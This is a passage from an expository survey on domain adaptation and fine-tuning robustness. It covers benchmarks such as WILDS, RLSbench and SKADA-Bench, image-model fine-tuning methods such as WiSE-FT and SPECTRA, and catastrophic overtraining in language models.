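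| CivilComments, toxicity | group mentioned | accuracy, worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 65.7 (masked language modelling) |
| Amazon, star ratings | reviewer | accuracy, 10th percentile of reviewers | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) | 52.3 (Pseudo-Label) |

Adaptation clearly helped on only two datasets, Camelyon17 and FMoW, and only with Noisy Student and SwAV. On Camelyon17, the other four methods did worse than the source-only model. DANN, for example, had an accuracy of 68.4% on images from a new hospital, compared with 82.0% for the source-only model.

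Some of the improvement on Camelyon17 required no target data. A source-only model scored 70.8% when trained on unaltered images and 82.0% when trained on randomly altered ones, with changes that included colour shifts imitating differences in staining between hospitals. If only the adapted model had been trained with these alterations, their benefit would have looked like an effect of adaptation. The source-only model's results also had a standard deviation of 7.4 points across repeated runs, compared with 2.0 for SwAV, so a single source-only run could easily be misleading.

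FixMatch and Noisy Student both train on pseudo-labels and altered images, but FixMatch scored 71.0% on Camelyon17 and Noisy Student 86.7%. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that FixMatch did worse because it changes its pseudo-labels in every batch from the start of training, when the model is still inaccurate. The successful methods also depended on image alterations that leave the label unchanged. Such alterations are well developed for photographs but not for molecular graphs, and cropping a picture of a wheat field can remove some of the wheat heads the model should find.

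For some datasets, Sagawa and colleagues had labels for the data they treated as unlabelled, and they also trained models on those labels. On FMoW, this raised accuracy by almost 24 points to 58.7%, while the best adaptation method raised it by 3. The images therefore contained a lot of useful information that adaptation without labels failed to extract. On the text datasets, even the true labels added less than 3 points, so no adaptation method had much to gain.

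To rule out faulty code, the team ran the same implementations on DomainNet, a standard benchmark, with photographs as the source and sketches as the target. Every method except CORAL beat the source-only model there. Success in adapting from photographs to sketches is therefore poor evidence that a method will work at another hospital or in another country.

### When the class frequencies also change

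Most benchmark datasets have nearly the same class frequencies in source and target. This favors alignment methods, because aligning the representations forces errors when class frequencies differ. In *RLSbench*, Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when class frequencies change along with the appearance of the classes. They called this relaxed label shift, since strict label shift keeps p(x|y) fixed.

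They used 14 datasets of images, text and tables, which gave 56 pairs of source and target. These included the tumour and satellite images from WILDS, income data from different states and years, and hospital readmissions from different periods. For each pair, they left the source unchanged and resampled the target to change its class frequencies. They drew the new frequencies from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random sets of proportions that add up to 1, and centred it on the original frequencies. A smaller value of the parameter α makes the draws vary more. With two equally common classes, the share of the first class has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at α = 10 and 41 points at α = 0.5, and at the lower value one class often nearly disappears.

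Garg and colleagues expanded the 56 pairs to 560 by using four values of α and the original frequencies, with two random draws for each. They trained more than 30,000 models on these pairs, covering 13 adaptation methods: five alignment methods, four forms of self-training, and four methods that adjust a few parameters of a trained source model using target data.

When class frequencies stayed the same or changed little, adaptation often beat the source-only model. As the change grew, the advantage shrank, and at α = 0.5 the popular methods other than Noisy Student fell below the source-only model. Earlier work had shown this weakness in alignment methods, and the other families of methods had it too. For example, one simple method recomputes a network's internal averages on target data, and a new mix of classes changes those averages even if every class looks the same as before.

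Garg and colleagues then combined two known corrections into a repair that works with nearly any adaptation method:

1. Balance the data during training. The developers sample the source so that every class is equally common. At the start of each pass through the data, the current model assigns pseudo-labels to the target cases, and the developers sample those so that every predicted class is equally common too. The adaptation method then runs on two sets with roughly matching class frequencies.
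2. Reweight the finished classifier. A model trained on balanced data expects balanced data, so the developers estimate the target's real class frequencies from its predictions and scale its probabilities to fit.

The repair often added 2 to 10 percentage points of accuracy when class frequencies changed greatly, and it changed accuracy by less than half a point when they stayed the same. With it, older methods did better than three methods designed specifically for this problem. Those three often did worse than the source-only model under severe shifts.

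The repair's balancing step relies on pseudo-labels, which may be wrong, and its reweighting step slightly hurt three methods on images when the class frequencies had hardly changed. No adaptation method was best on every type of data. With the repair, FixMatch did best on images and a version of DANN did best on tabular data. On text, the source-only model with reweighted probabilities did best, so correcting the class frequencies helped more there than adapting the features.

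A more basic problem is that the estimators of class frequency assume strict label shift, which the benchmark violates by design. When Moffett and colleagues moved a breast tumour classifier from Duke to Emory, its false-alarm rate doubled because the benign images looked different. An estimator that assumes benign images look the same at both sites would attribute the extra flags to extra cancers, and would put prevalence at Emory at 35% or more, when the true figure was 26%. Reweighting would then raise the predicted risks for a group in which most of the alarms were already false.

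### Choosing settings without target labels

Every adaptation method has settings, such as the strength of the alignment penalty or the number of training steps. In ordinary supervised learning, developers try several settings and keep the one that scores best on held-out labelled data. They can't do this for a target domain without target labels. Benchmark researchers do have target labels, and many have used them to choose settings.

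Choosing settings by their accuracy on labelled target cases inflates published results in two ways. It gives the method information that no user would have, and if researchers report accuracy on the same cases, the chosen setting's score is partly luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, but their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the 20 will score about 84% on average. The source-only model usually has fewer settings to try, so it benefits less.

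In RLSbench, Garg and colleagues compared stopping training at the best source accuracy with stopping at the best target accuracy. The choice made a difference of about 2 points on images and 8 points on tabular data, which is as large as the gains claimed for many published methods.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this problem. It tests 20 "shallow" methods, which adapt fixed features, on eight real datasets with 51 source-target pairs, and several deep methods on four of the datasets. The researchers chose the settings using scores that need no target labels, then chose them again using target labels to see how much the results changed. They measured final accuracy on separate test cases, so the difference between the two sets of results reflects the extra information in the labels more than luck.

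The most reliable score was circular validation, which had a correlation of 0.71 with target accuracy. This method adapts a model from source to target, treats its predictions there as true labels, adapts back to the source, and measures how many of the original source labels it recovers. Importance weighting, which scores a model by its weighted accuracy on source cases, had a correlation of 0.56, and a third score had 0.34. The other three had correlations of 0.06 or less. One of them simply favours confident predictions, so it would give a perfect score to a model that confidently assigns every case to the same class.

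Even the better scores can be badly wrong. Lalou and colleagues found that a value near 1 on circular validation or importance weighting could accompany any target accuracy from 50% to 100%. The brightness rule from the earlier two-hospital example shows how this can happen with circular validation. The rule gets every case at the new hospital wrong. But a second model trained on its predictions, also using only brightness, labels every case at the old hospital correctly, so the rule gets a perfect circular validation score.

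With realistic selection, in which settings are chosen without target labels, a popular deep alignment method called DeepCORAL scored 77% on Office31, a set of photographs of office objects. The source-only model scored the same. DeepCORAL scored 82% when its settings were chosen using target labels, but that five-point gain is not available to anyone without those labels. Some shallow methods lost up to 10 points when their settings were chosen without target labels.

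LinOT, the shallow method with the best average rank, applies a linear transformation that makes the source data resemble the target. Averaged over the eight real datasets, the source-only model scored about 65%, LinOT 71%, and a model trained on target labels 87%, so LinOT closed about a quarter of the gap. More flexible methods sometimes raised accuracy much more, but they also lowered it more when they failed. One raised accuracy on newsgroup posts from 59% to 97% but lowered it on brain signals from 55% to 52%. Reweighting mostly changed accuracy very little, possibly because the domains didn't overlap enough for the weights to be useful.

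These results are still slightly optimistic. Lalou and colleagues chose for each method the score that gave it the best average accuracy on the real target domains, so target labels influenced the choice. Sagawa and colleagues also helped their methods a little by tuning them on labelled data from separate validation domains. Most of the methods in WILDS failed even with this help, which makes the negative results more convincing.

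### Stronger initial models

Nearly all the adaptation results above date from 2021 to 2024 and come from networks such as ResNet-50 and DistilBERT, which are small by 2026 standards. They cannot establish whether adaptation still helps when the initial model is a current foundation model, trained on very large and varied data, but they do provide some evidence about what happens as the initial model improves.

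The cleanest comparison comes from simulated data. Lalou and colleagues repeated their tests with three classifiers of increasing flexibility. The conditional shift in the table changed how inputs relate to labels in a way that moving the inputs could largely undo. They adapted to covariate shift by reweighting and to conditional shift by mapping the source inputs onto the target.

| Simulated shift | Classifier | Source-only | Adapted | Trained on target labels |
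|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | logistic regression | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Covariate | support vector machine | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Covariate | XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Conditional | logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Conditional | support vector machine | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Conditional | XGBoost | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

Under covariate shift, a better classifier removed the need for adaptation, as theory would suggest. Under conditional shift, it learned the source relation just as well, but that relation was wrong for the target, and adaptation helped at least as much as it had with a weaker classifier. Under simulated label shift, the same mapping cut XGBoost's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.59.

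The results on real datasets are less tidy, but they also suggest that adaptation can only make up the initial model's shortfall. Lalou and colleagues used pretrained language models to turn text into features. With these features, the shortfall was small on Amazon reviews, where a source-only classifier scored 70%, one trained on target labels scored 73%, and no adaptation method beat the source-only score. It was still large on newsgroup posts, where the source-only classifier scored 59%, the one trained on target labels scored 100%, and two adaptation methods reached 97%.

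Results on images are similar. On Office31, a fine-tuned ResNet-50 without adaptation scored 77%, while the best shallow adaptation method, using features from an older network, scored 66%. Upgrading the network raised the score far more than adapting the old one did. Adaptation still helped the better network, and the best deep method raised its score to 83%.

Earlier researchers had improved language models by continuing their pretraining on unlabelled biomedical and computer science papers. In WILDS, the same technique did not improve results on online comments and product reviews, perhaps, Sagawa and colleagues suggest, because BERT's original training text was already closer to these. The same explanation may apply to larger models. A foundation model's pretraining data probably covers many more domains, so adaptation should add less on familiar kinds of data. Adaptation could still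 help with a new type of scanner or a changed labelling rule, but developers would have to test that on labelled cases from their own domain.

### What the choice of domains leaves open

Benchmark builders choose which domains to include, and this affects what the results mean. WILDS includes datasets because models perform noticeably worse on their target domains, so it can't be used to estimate how often moving a model to a new hospital hurts performance. RLSbench draws its class frequencies at random, with α controlling how much they change. Popular methods fail at α = 0.5, but nobody measured how often class frequencies change that much in practice.

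The number of comparisons can also make a benchmark look broader than it is. The 560 pairs in RLSbench come from 14 datasets, and pairs from the same dataset share images, classes and sometimes quirks. In SKADA-Bench, 24 of the 51 pairs come from two datasets, Office-Home and Amazon reviews. A method's average score therefore depends on how many pairs the benchmark includes from each dataset.

Benchmarks are much better at refuting general claims than at proving them. One fair test in which DANN lowers accuracy by almost 14 points at a new hospital can show that adaptation is not safe by default. A developer who wants to know whether adaptation will help at a particular hospital needs labelled cases from that hospital. A few hundred may be enough to detect a drop that large, even if they are too few to train on.

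These benchmarks also mostly test an adapted model on the target it was adapted to, which doesn't show whether adaptation makes it more robust to the next change. The WILDS results do include accuracy on the source domains after adaptation. On Camelyon17, SwAV raised source-domain accuracy from 90.6% to 92.3%, while DANN lowered it to 86.9%. On PovertyMap, every adapted model became less accurate in both the source countries and the new ones. Researchers have to adapt a model to one domain and then test it on others to learn how adaptation affects robustness more generally.

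## Experiments on fine-tuned image models: how adaptation changes robustness

Experiments on fine-tuned image models usually report both in-distribution accuracy, measured on new images like those used for fine-tuning, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on other datasets. Most of the experiments use ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and test sets with the same classes. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected using ImageNet's original procedure. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, while ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch contain paintings, sculptures and drawings.

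The results seem to conflict. Ordinary fine-tuning has made some models lose most of their out-of-distribution accuracy, yet two recent studies found that fine-tuning made pathology models more robust.

### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too, so a gain on shifted data may only mean that the model has become better in general. To calculate effective robustness, which removes this influence, researchers test many standard models on both datasets and fit a curve β that predicts out-of-distribution accuracy from in-distribution accuracy. Then

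effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − β(in-distribution accuracy)

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, fitted a straight line after converting each accuracy a to its log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)). For ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line is

log-odds on ImageNetV2 = 0.92 × log-odds on ImageNet − 0.49

A model with 60% accuracy on ImageNet should therefore reach about 47% on ImageNetV2. If it reaches 52%, its effective robustness is 5 points. Suppose more fine-tuning raises its accuracy to 80% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2. The second figure matches the line's prediction, so its effective robustness is now zero, although it classifies far more of the shifted images correctly than before.

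Andreassen and colleagues observed this pattern in real networks. They took networks pretrained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the data. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 rose, peaked and then vanished, while accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 kept rising. On ObjectNet and ImageNet-R, some effective robustness remained at the end of fine-tuning. Networks trained from scratch never had a significant amount. Larger networks and larger pretraining sets gave higher peaks.

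At their peak, the robust networks also made unusual predictions. Every standard model misclassified the same 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, but the best robust network got 237 of these right, about a tenth. The researchers inspected all 237 and found no pattern.

Reducing forgetting did not prevent the decline in effective robustness, though forgetting had seemed a likely cause. When the team fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet images into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but the network retained no more effective robustness than it did without them. Reusing the original class labels and varying the difficulty of the training examples did not help either.

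Stopping at the peak is not an obvious solution either, because the network is then less accurate on both datasets than it could be. A hospital would normally prefer the 69% model in the example above to the 52% one. The lost effective robustness still matters because the network once handled shifted images better than its general accuracy would suggest, and ordinary fine-tuning did not preserve this advantage.

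### How a new output layer distorts features

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) give one explanation in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. A new task usually needs a new output layer, the part of the network that turns features into a prediction, and this layer starts with random weights.

A very small network shows what can go wrong. Suppose it estimates the diameter of a tumour as v × (a × signal from scanner A + b × signal from scanner B). Each image comes from one scanner, whose signal equals the true diameter, and the other signal is zero. The pretrained feature weights a and b are both 1, which is correct. The output weight v should also be 1, but it starts at 2. The developers then fine-tune all the weights on images from scanner A.

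1. At first, every estimate is twice the true diameter, so the errors and the resulting updates are large.
2. Training can reduce the errors by lowering v or a. The update to each is proportional to the current value of the other, so a initially moves twice as fast as v.
3. Images from scanner A contain no signal from scanner B, so b does not move at all.
4. If the training steps are small, v ends at 1.82 and a at 0.55. Their product is 1, so every estimate for scanner A is correct.
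5. For scanner B, b is still 1 but v is 1.82, so every estimate is 82% too large.

The pretrained feature was right for both scanners, and fine-tuning on one of them made the model worse on the other. In real networks, different inputs share most of the weights, so fine-tuning on one kind of input also changes the features for others. But features still change most for inputs that resemble the new data, and the output layer adjusts to those changed features.

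The remedy is to fine-tune in two stages, first training only the output layer and then the whole network. In the example, the first stage brings v to 1. No error remains, so the second stage leaves a unchanged and the estimates are right for both scanners. In practice, the features rarely fit the new task perfectly, so the second stage still changes them, but usually less than if it had started with a random output layer.

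Distorted features cannot fully explain the loss of robustness. Andreassen and colleagues also examined CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can classify an image without fine-tuning by comparing it with the class names written as text, a method called zero-shot classification. CLIP had high effective robustness when used this way, but none after its developers trained an output layer on ImageNet, even though its features had not changed. The output layer can learn to rely on features that are useful only for ImageNet.

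### Averaging weights and staying close to the initial model

Another approach is to fine-tune as usual and then go part of the way back. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) call their version WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. It averages each weight of the initial model with the corresponding weight of the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α) θ_initial + α θ_fine-tuned

Here θ stands for all the weights. Setting α to 0 gives the initial model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network, so running it takes no more compute than running either original. Averaging weights is different from averaging predictions, and it would usually produce a useless network if the two networks were unrelated. It can work here because both networks come from the same starting point. The initial model must also have a working output layer, which CLIP's zero-shot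 classifier provides.

Developers still have to choose α, and without labelled cases from other domains, this is as hard as choosing the settings of an adaptation method. If they go by accuracy on the fine-tuning data alone, they will tend to choose a high value.

Regularisation keeps the model close to its starting point during training. The developers minimise

error on the new data + λ × distance from the initial model

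where a larger λ allows less change. Methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance. Some compare the weights. One of these, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), gives a larger penalty to changes in weights that mattered more for the earlier task. Other methods compare the features that the two models compute from the new images, or their outputs, as learning without forgetting (LwF) does.

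Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, argue that these distances are imperfect stand-ins for what matters, which is how the model responds to unfamiliar inputs. They therefore compare the two models' outputs on altered images. If x̃ is a randomly altered copy of a training image, f₀ the initial model and f the model in training, their first penalty is the average of

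|f(x̃) − f₀(x̃)|²

A second penalty discourages f from giving different predictions for an image and its altered copy. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned four CLIP networks on ImageNet. They report that using both penalties gave all four networks better in-distribution accuracy than ordinary fine-tuning and better out-of-distribution accuracy than the initial model. Earlier penalties worked on only some of the networks.

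The altered images are a weak point in this method because they come from the fine-tuning data and represent only changes that an image-editing routine can make. Robustness to simulated changes often fails to carry over to natural ones. The first penalty is also appropriate only if the initial model is right. If pathologists have changed their criterion for malignancy, the penalty pulls the model back towards the old diagnoses.

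### When the strongest initial models lose most

*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares many of these methods on ImageNet-RIB, a benchmark of eight ImageNet variants. These include the four described above, as well as cartoons and simulated corruptions. The researchers fine-tune a model on one variant and average the changes in its accuracy on the other seven. They repeat this with each variant as the fine-tuning data and average the eight results.

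The table compares three vision transformers that have the same design but different first pretraining datasets: ImageNet-1K (the standard ImageNet), ImageNet-21K (14 million images) and LAION-2B (two billion captioned images). Changes are in percentage points.

| | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-21K | LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before fine-tuning (%) | 42.7 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | +1.3 | −5.5 | −38.1 |
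| Output layer only | +0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 |
| Two stages | +2.3 | −2.6 | −37.1 |
| Penalty on outputs (LwF) | +3.1 | −1.0 | −33.9 |
| Penalty on weights (EWC) | +2.8 | +0.6 | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT | +3.6 | +1.7 | −21.6 |
| Average of four models' weights | +3.9 | +2.2 | −17.9 |

The LAION-2B model was the best of the three before ordinary fine-tuning but by far the worst afterwards, with an average accuracy of about 23%, compared with 44% for the ImageNet-1K model. Averaging the initial model with three fine-tuned versions (ordinary, LwF and EWC), shown in the last row, gave the best results for the two models pretrained on ImageNet data. Training only the output layer protected the LAION-2B model best, but Hwang and colleagues note that models trained this way tend to learn the new dataset less well.

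Two-stage training halved the loss for the ImageNet-21K model but reduced it by only one point for the LAION-2B model. A random output layer cannot explain the collapse, because all three models already had an output layer trained on ImageNet-1K. The LwF penalty also protected the LAION-2B model much less than the EWC penalty did. This may be because LwF compares outputs only on the new images and does not constrain them on others.

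The collapse also occurred without a new domain. When the team fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation images, the LAION-2B model's accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 68.8% to 36.3%, although it had already trained on a much larger set of similar photographs. The ImageNet-1K model's accuracy rose slightly, from 38.0% to 40.9%. In a separate test, losses grew as the number of ImageNet training images shrank, so the size of the fine-tuning set seems to matter a great deal.

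The models in the table also differ in their type of pretraining, since the LAION-2B model was first trained on captions and the others on class labels. But the pattern also holds among caption-trained models. In a smaller network used as a zero-shot classifier, fine-tuning caused a loss of 7.3 points after pretraining on 100 million LAION images, 23.8 after 400 million and 33.0 after two billion.

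Much of the loss comes from the training settings. The main experiments used the same optimiser and learning rate for every model. When Hwang and colleagues switched to AdamW, another common optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.00001, the LAION-2B model lost 4.8 points instead of 38.1. The models pretrained on LAION-2B and on OpenAI's data were still the least robust of those with this design. The ranking is therefore better established than the size of the loss, and a developer who fine-tunes with settings like these may lose little robustness.

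Updating fewer weights does not reliably preserve robustness. LoRA trains small additions to the network and leaves the original weights fixed. With a trained output layer, the LAION-2B model lost 3.6 points under LoRA. With the zero-shot classifier, it lost 52.5 points, compared with 37.4 under ordinary fine-tuning, and kept almost no accuracy on the other datasets. When Hwang and colleagues froze the layer whose features changed most, the drop grew to 50.1 points. They concluded that the change in that layer accompanied the collapse but did not cause it.

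### Adversarial robustness and accuracy on new domains

Fine-tuning can affect resistance to attacks differently from accuracy on new domains. Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues tracked both during training in *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025). They fine-tuned 231 models from a vision transformer that had no special defence against attacks, using seven strategies and six datasets. They used five datasets to measure adversarial robustness, meaning accuracy on images that an attacker has altered to cause errors. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image.

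On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 classes, accuracy on normal images reached about 90% within 1,000 training steps. Accuracy on attacked images rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell to about 10% by the end. The same rise and fall occurred with all seven strategies. The rise is partly automatic because the new output layer starts out random, so the model initially classifies almost no images correctly, attacked or not. But the later fall occurred while accuracy on normal images held steady or improved.

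Li and colleagues think that the model first uses its pretrained features, then learns faint patterns. These patterns help with the new task, but tiny changes to an image can reverse them. Their experiments fit this idea, but the formula they offer to support it does not hold. The formula implies that updating every weight makes the model rely on weaker patterns, but in their simplified model, full fine-tuning only doubles every weight, which cannot change any classification.

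Each strategy's score was the area under its curve of best trade-offs between accuracy and adversarial robustness. BitFit, which updates only the constants that a network adds at each layer, scored highest on the two simplest datasets. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, scored highest on the other three. Some differences were tiny. On Caltech-256, for example, Compacter scored 0.34 and BitFit 0.33. Full fine-tuning and training only the output layer scored below average on all five datasets.

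To test natural distribution change, the team used DomainNet, whose domains include photographs, clip art and quick drawings. They fine-tuned on one domain and tested on the others. Out-of-distribution accuracy rose along with in-distribution accuracy, with no trade-off between them, then levelled off at a lower value. Full fine-tuning gave the highest average, 73%, and training only the output layer gave the lowest, 61%.

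In ImageNet-RIB, by contrast, training only the output layer best preserved the robustness of the strongest models. Much of the difference comes from the models' starting points. Hwang and colleagues started with models that could already classify the test images and measured how much accuracy they lost in fine-tuning. Li and colleagues started with a model that had no output layer for DomainNet's classes, so its accuracy could hardly fall and its features needed more adjustment. Li and colleagues also averaged each model's peak out-of-distribution accuracy, which a developer could not identify without labels from the other domains.

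### Fine-tuning against scanner and stain differences

Fine-tuning has had the opposite effect on pathology foundation models, which turn small image tiles of stained tissue into features that other developers use to build diagnostic tools. These features often reveal which laboratory prepared the tissue or which scanner produced the image, so a diagnostic tool may learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

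Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, fine-tuned ten such models to reduce this dependence. They measured robustness with PathoROB, a benchmark with images from 34 medical centres. For each tile, the benchmark finds the tiles with the most similar features and counts two kinds of neighbour. SO is the number from the same biological class but another centre, and OS is the number from another class but the same centre. The robustness index is

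SO / (SO + OS)

The average index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten models improved. The change was especially clear for Phikon-v2, tested on lymph node images from five Dutch centres that had supplied no fine-tuning data. Its features grouped the images largely by centre before fine-tuning, and mostly by whether the tissue contained cancer afterwards.

The index can rise without any gain in diagnostic accuracy. Suppose a tile has 100 neighbours, of which 80 share both its class and its centre, 10 are SO and 10 are OS. The index is 0.5. If fine-tuning replaces 30 of the 80 with tiles of the same class from other centres, the index rises to 0.8, but 90 of the 100 neighbours still share the tile's class. Filiot and colleagues call the index a useful proxy that does not directly measure robustness on tasks such as predicting survival.

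They also tested the models on three benchmarks of practical tasks, and the gains were small. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411, and the average score on 63 slide-level tasks rose from 54.9 to 56.6. The paper's headline figure, a 43% improvement in performance, is the average fall in the models' summed ranks. Ranks can change a lot when many models have similar scores.

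Fine-tuning also made all ten models more resistant to adversarial attacks. Their average score on a measure of the damage from these attacks fell from 35.3 to 26.2. Fine-tuning therefore does not have to reduce adversarial robustness, although it did in the experiments of Li and colleagues. The improvement is hard to explain because Filiot and colleagues have not published their training objective or data. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) notes that the preprint had no method section as of September 2026.

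That second study introduces an openly documented method, SPECTRA. Its training images come from a dataset in which researchers stained thin slices of 46 tissue types in 13 ways and scanned each on seven machines. They aligned the images so that every location appears in all 91 combinations. Training then works as follows:

1. Choose two combinations of scanner and stain, and the same 900 locations in both.
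2. Take a tile from the first combination and compare its features with those of all 900 tiles from the second.
3. Adjust the network so that the tile becomes more similar to its counterpart and less similar to the other 899.
4. Repeat this for every tile, in both directions.

All 900 candidates have the same scanner and stain, so the network has to use the tissue to find the right one. The method needs no diagnostic labels and trains LoRA additions amounting to less than 5% of the network's weights.

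SPECTRA was applied to seven models, with two scanners and three stains kept out of training. On the 41 combinations that included at least one of these, the share of tiles matched to the right counterpart on another scanner rose from 75–98%, depending on the model, to over 99%. For matches across stains, it rose from 56–83% to 88–93%. The tissue locations were the same as in training, so the experiment tests new scanners and stains but not new tissue.

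The robustness index rose by between 0.048 and 0.366. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the developers also used the index to decide when to stop training. The accuracy of classifying PathoROB tiles by their neighbours hardly changed (between −0.005 and +0.003), much as in the example with 100 neighbours. Average AUC on 38 slide-level tasks rose for every model, by between 0.009 and 0.038. This is better evidence, because the developers did not use these tasks to decide when to stop training.

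SPECTRA also worsened calibration for four of the seven models. On one tissue classification dataset, TCGA-uniform, scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of 5 points. In the collection behind this dataset, each source site's code corresponds to a single type of cancer, so a model can do well by recognising where an image came from. The lower scores may mean that the models stopped using this shortcut, or that they lost useful biological information. The developers say their experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

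### Why the results differ

Ordinary fine-tuning optimises only for accuracy on the new data. If two features predict the labels in that data equally well, nothing in the training favours the one that also works elsewhere, just as nothing favoured outline over brightness in the two-hospital example. Weight averaging and regularisation add the assumption that the initial model was already accurate on other domains. SPECTRA instead uses evidence from paired images, which show the same tissue under different conditions, and its training penalises features that change when only the scanner or stain does.

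Paired scans can teach a model only about the changes that appear in the pairs. They can't teach it that a disease looks different in older patients, or that pathologists have changed a diagnostic criterion. The pathology studies suggest that developers can make a model less sensitive to a particular change if they know to expect it and can collect examples that isolate it. They don't support the broader claim that fine-tuning makes models robust.

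The scores also measure different things. For the model that went from 60% to 80% on ImageNet and from 52% to 69% on ImageNetV2, Hwang and colleagues would record a 17-point gain on the shifted images. Andreassen and colleagues would record a fall in effective robustness from 5 points to zero. Li and colleagues would conclude that out-of-distribution accuracy had risen with ImageNet accuracy. The robustness index could rise or fall, because it depends on which images have similar features, not on how many the model classifies correctly.

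A hospital deciding whether to replace its model needs the first comparison, the change in accuracy, for each place it will use the model. Neither pathology study tested what happens if the hospital then fine-tunes the improved network on its own diagnoses. The benchmarks train small predictors on fixed features. Andreassen and colleagues found that one extra round of fine-tuning on ImageNet lowered a network's peak effective robustness on its next task by about a point. So the gains from SPECTRA might also shrink once someone fine-tunes the whole network again.

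## Experiments on adapted language models: the part played by the initial model

When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned image models, those with the largest pretraining datasets lost the most accuracy on other data. Researchers have since found a similar pattern in language models and tried to explain the size of the loss. Most of their evidence concerns how sensitive the initial model is to changes in its weights and how much fine-tuning changes its answers on the new task.

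Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text. The result is called a base model. Developers then fine-tune it to follow instructions or to work in a field such as medicine. Fine-tuning can make the model lose earlier abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

In this literature, "out-of-distribution" usually means any task that differs from the fine-tuning data, such as common-sense questions after training on dialogues. The experiments therefore show whether a model keeps its old abilities, but give only indirect evidence of how it would handle data from a new hospital or a later year.

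### Longer pretraining can increase the loss

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same data, using the learning rate (the size of each training step) that worked best for it.

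Before fine-tuning, later checkpoints were always better. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of dialogues for training assistants, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining did up to 3% worse at following instructions than the one with 2.3 trillion. It also did about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks, which put it level with the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion. Springer and colleagues call this effect catastrophic overtraining.

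The effect did not appear in every experiment. When the team taught OLMo-1B to answer questions about images, results on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, although some text abilities declined. OLMo-7B showed no overtraining up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight. The smaller model began to decline at about 2,500 tokens per weight, so the larger one may not have been trained long enough to show the effect.

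The checkpoints also differed in learning rate, because OLMo's developers had lowered it as pretraining went on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added the same amount of random noise to each model's weights and measured how much worse it predicted ordinary text. The damage grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens. At first the benefit of more pretraining outweighed the damage, but eventually the damage grew faster than the benefit.

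Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. Developers can compensate for a sensitive model by lowering the learning rate, but the model may then learn the new task less well. Even when the team chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, very long pretraining made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting general text for four of the six tasks, and worse at the new task itself for two.

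Their theory explains how a better model can be more fragile. It uses a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, starting with the strongest. Learning a feature of strength σ removes σ² from the error. But noise in the weights can now disturb that feature, which adds at least 2dγ²σ to the error, where d is the number of inputs and γ the standard deviation of the noise. Learning the feature is therefore harmful whenever

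σ < 2dγ²

With 100 inputs and γ = 0.05, the limit is 0.5. A feature of strength 1 removes 1 from the error and adds 0.5 through noise. A feature of strength 0.3 removes only 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the network's error after the noise would have been lower without it.

Fine-tuning can do the same kind of damage. In the simplified theory, it changes the strength of features that the network has learned and leaves the others at zero. Suppose a feature has strength 0.3 in the pretraining task and 0.7 in the new one. A network that never learned the feature has an error of 0.3² = 0.09 on the pretraining task before and after fine-tuning. A network that learned it starts with no error on that task but ends with (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. However, it does better on the new task, because the other network cannot use the feature there either.

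Springer and colleagues prove that overtraining is inevitable in this setting if the new task differs enough from the old one and fine-tuning is unconstrained. Penalising changes from the initial model delays overtraining but makes the network worse at the new task. They leave open how the choice of optimiser and pretraining data affects overtraining, and whether replaying old data, two-stage fine-tuning or weight averaging would prevent it.

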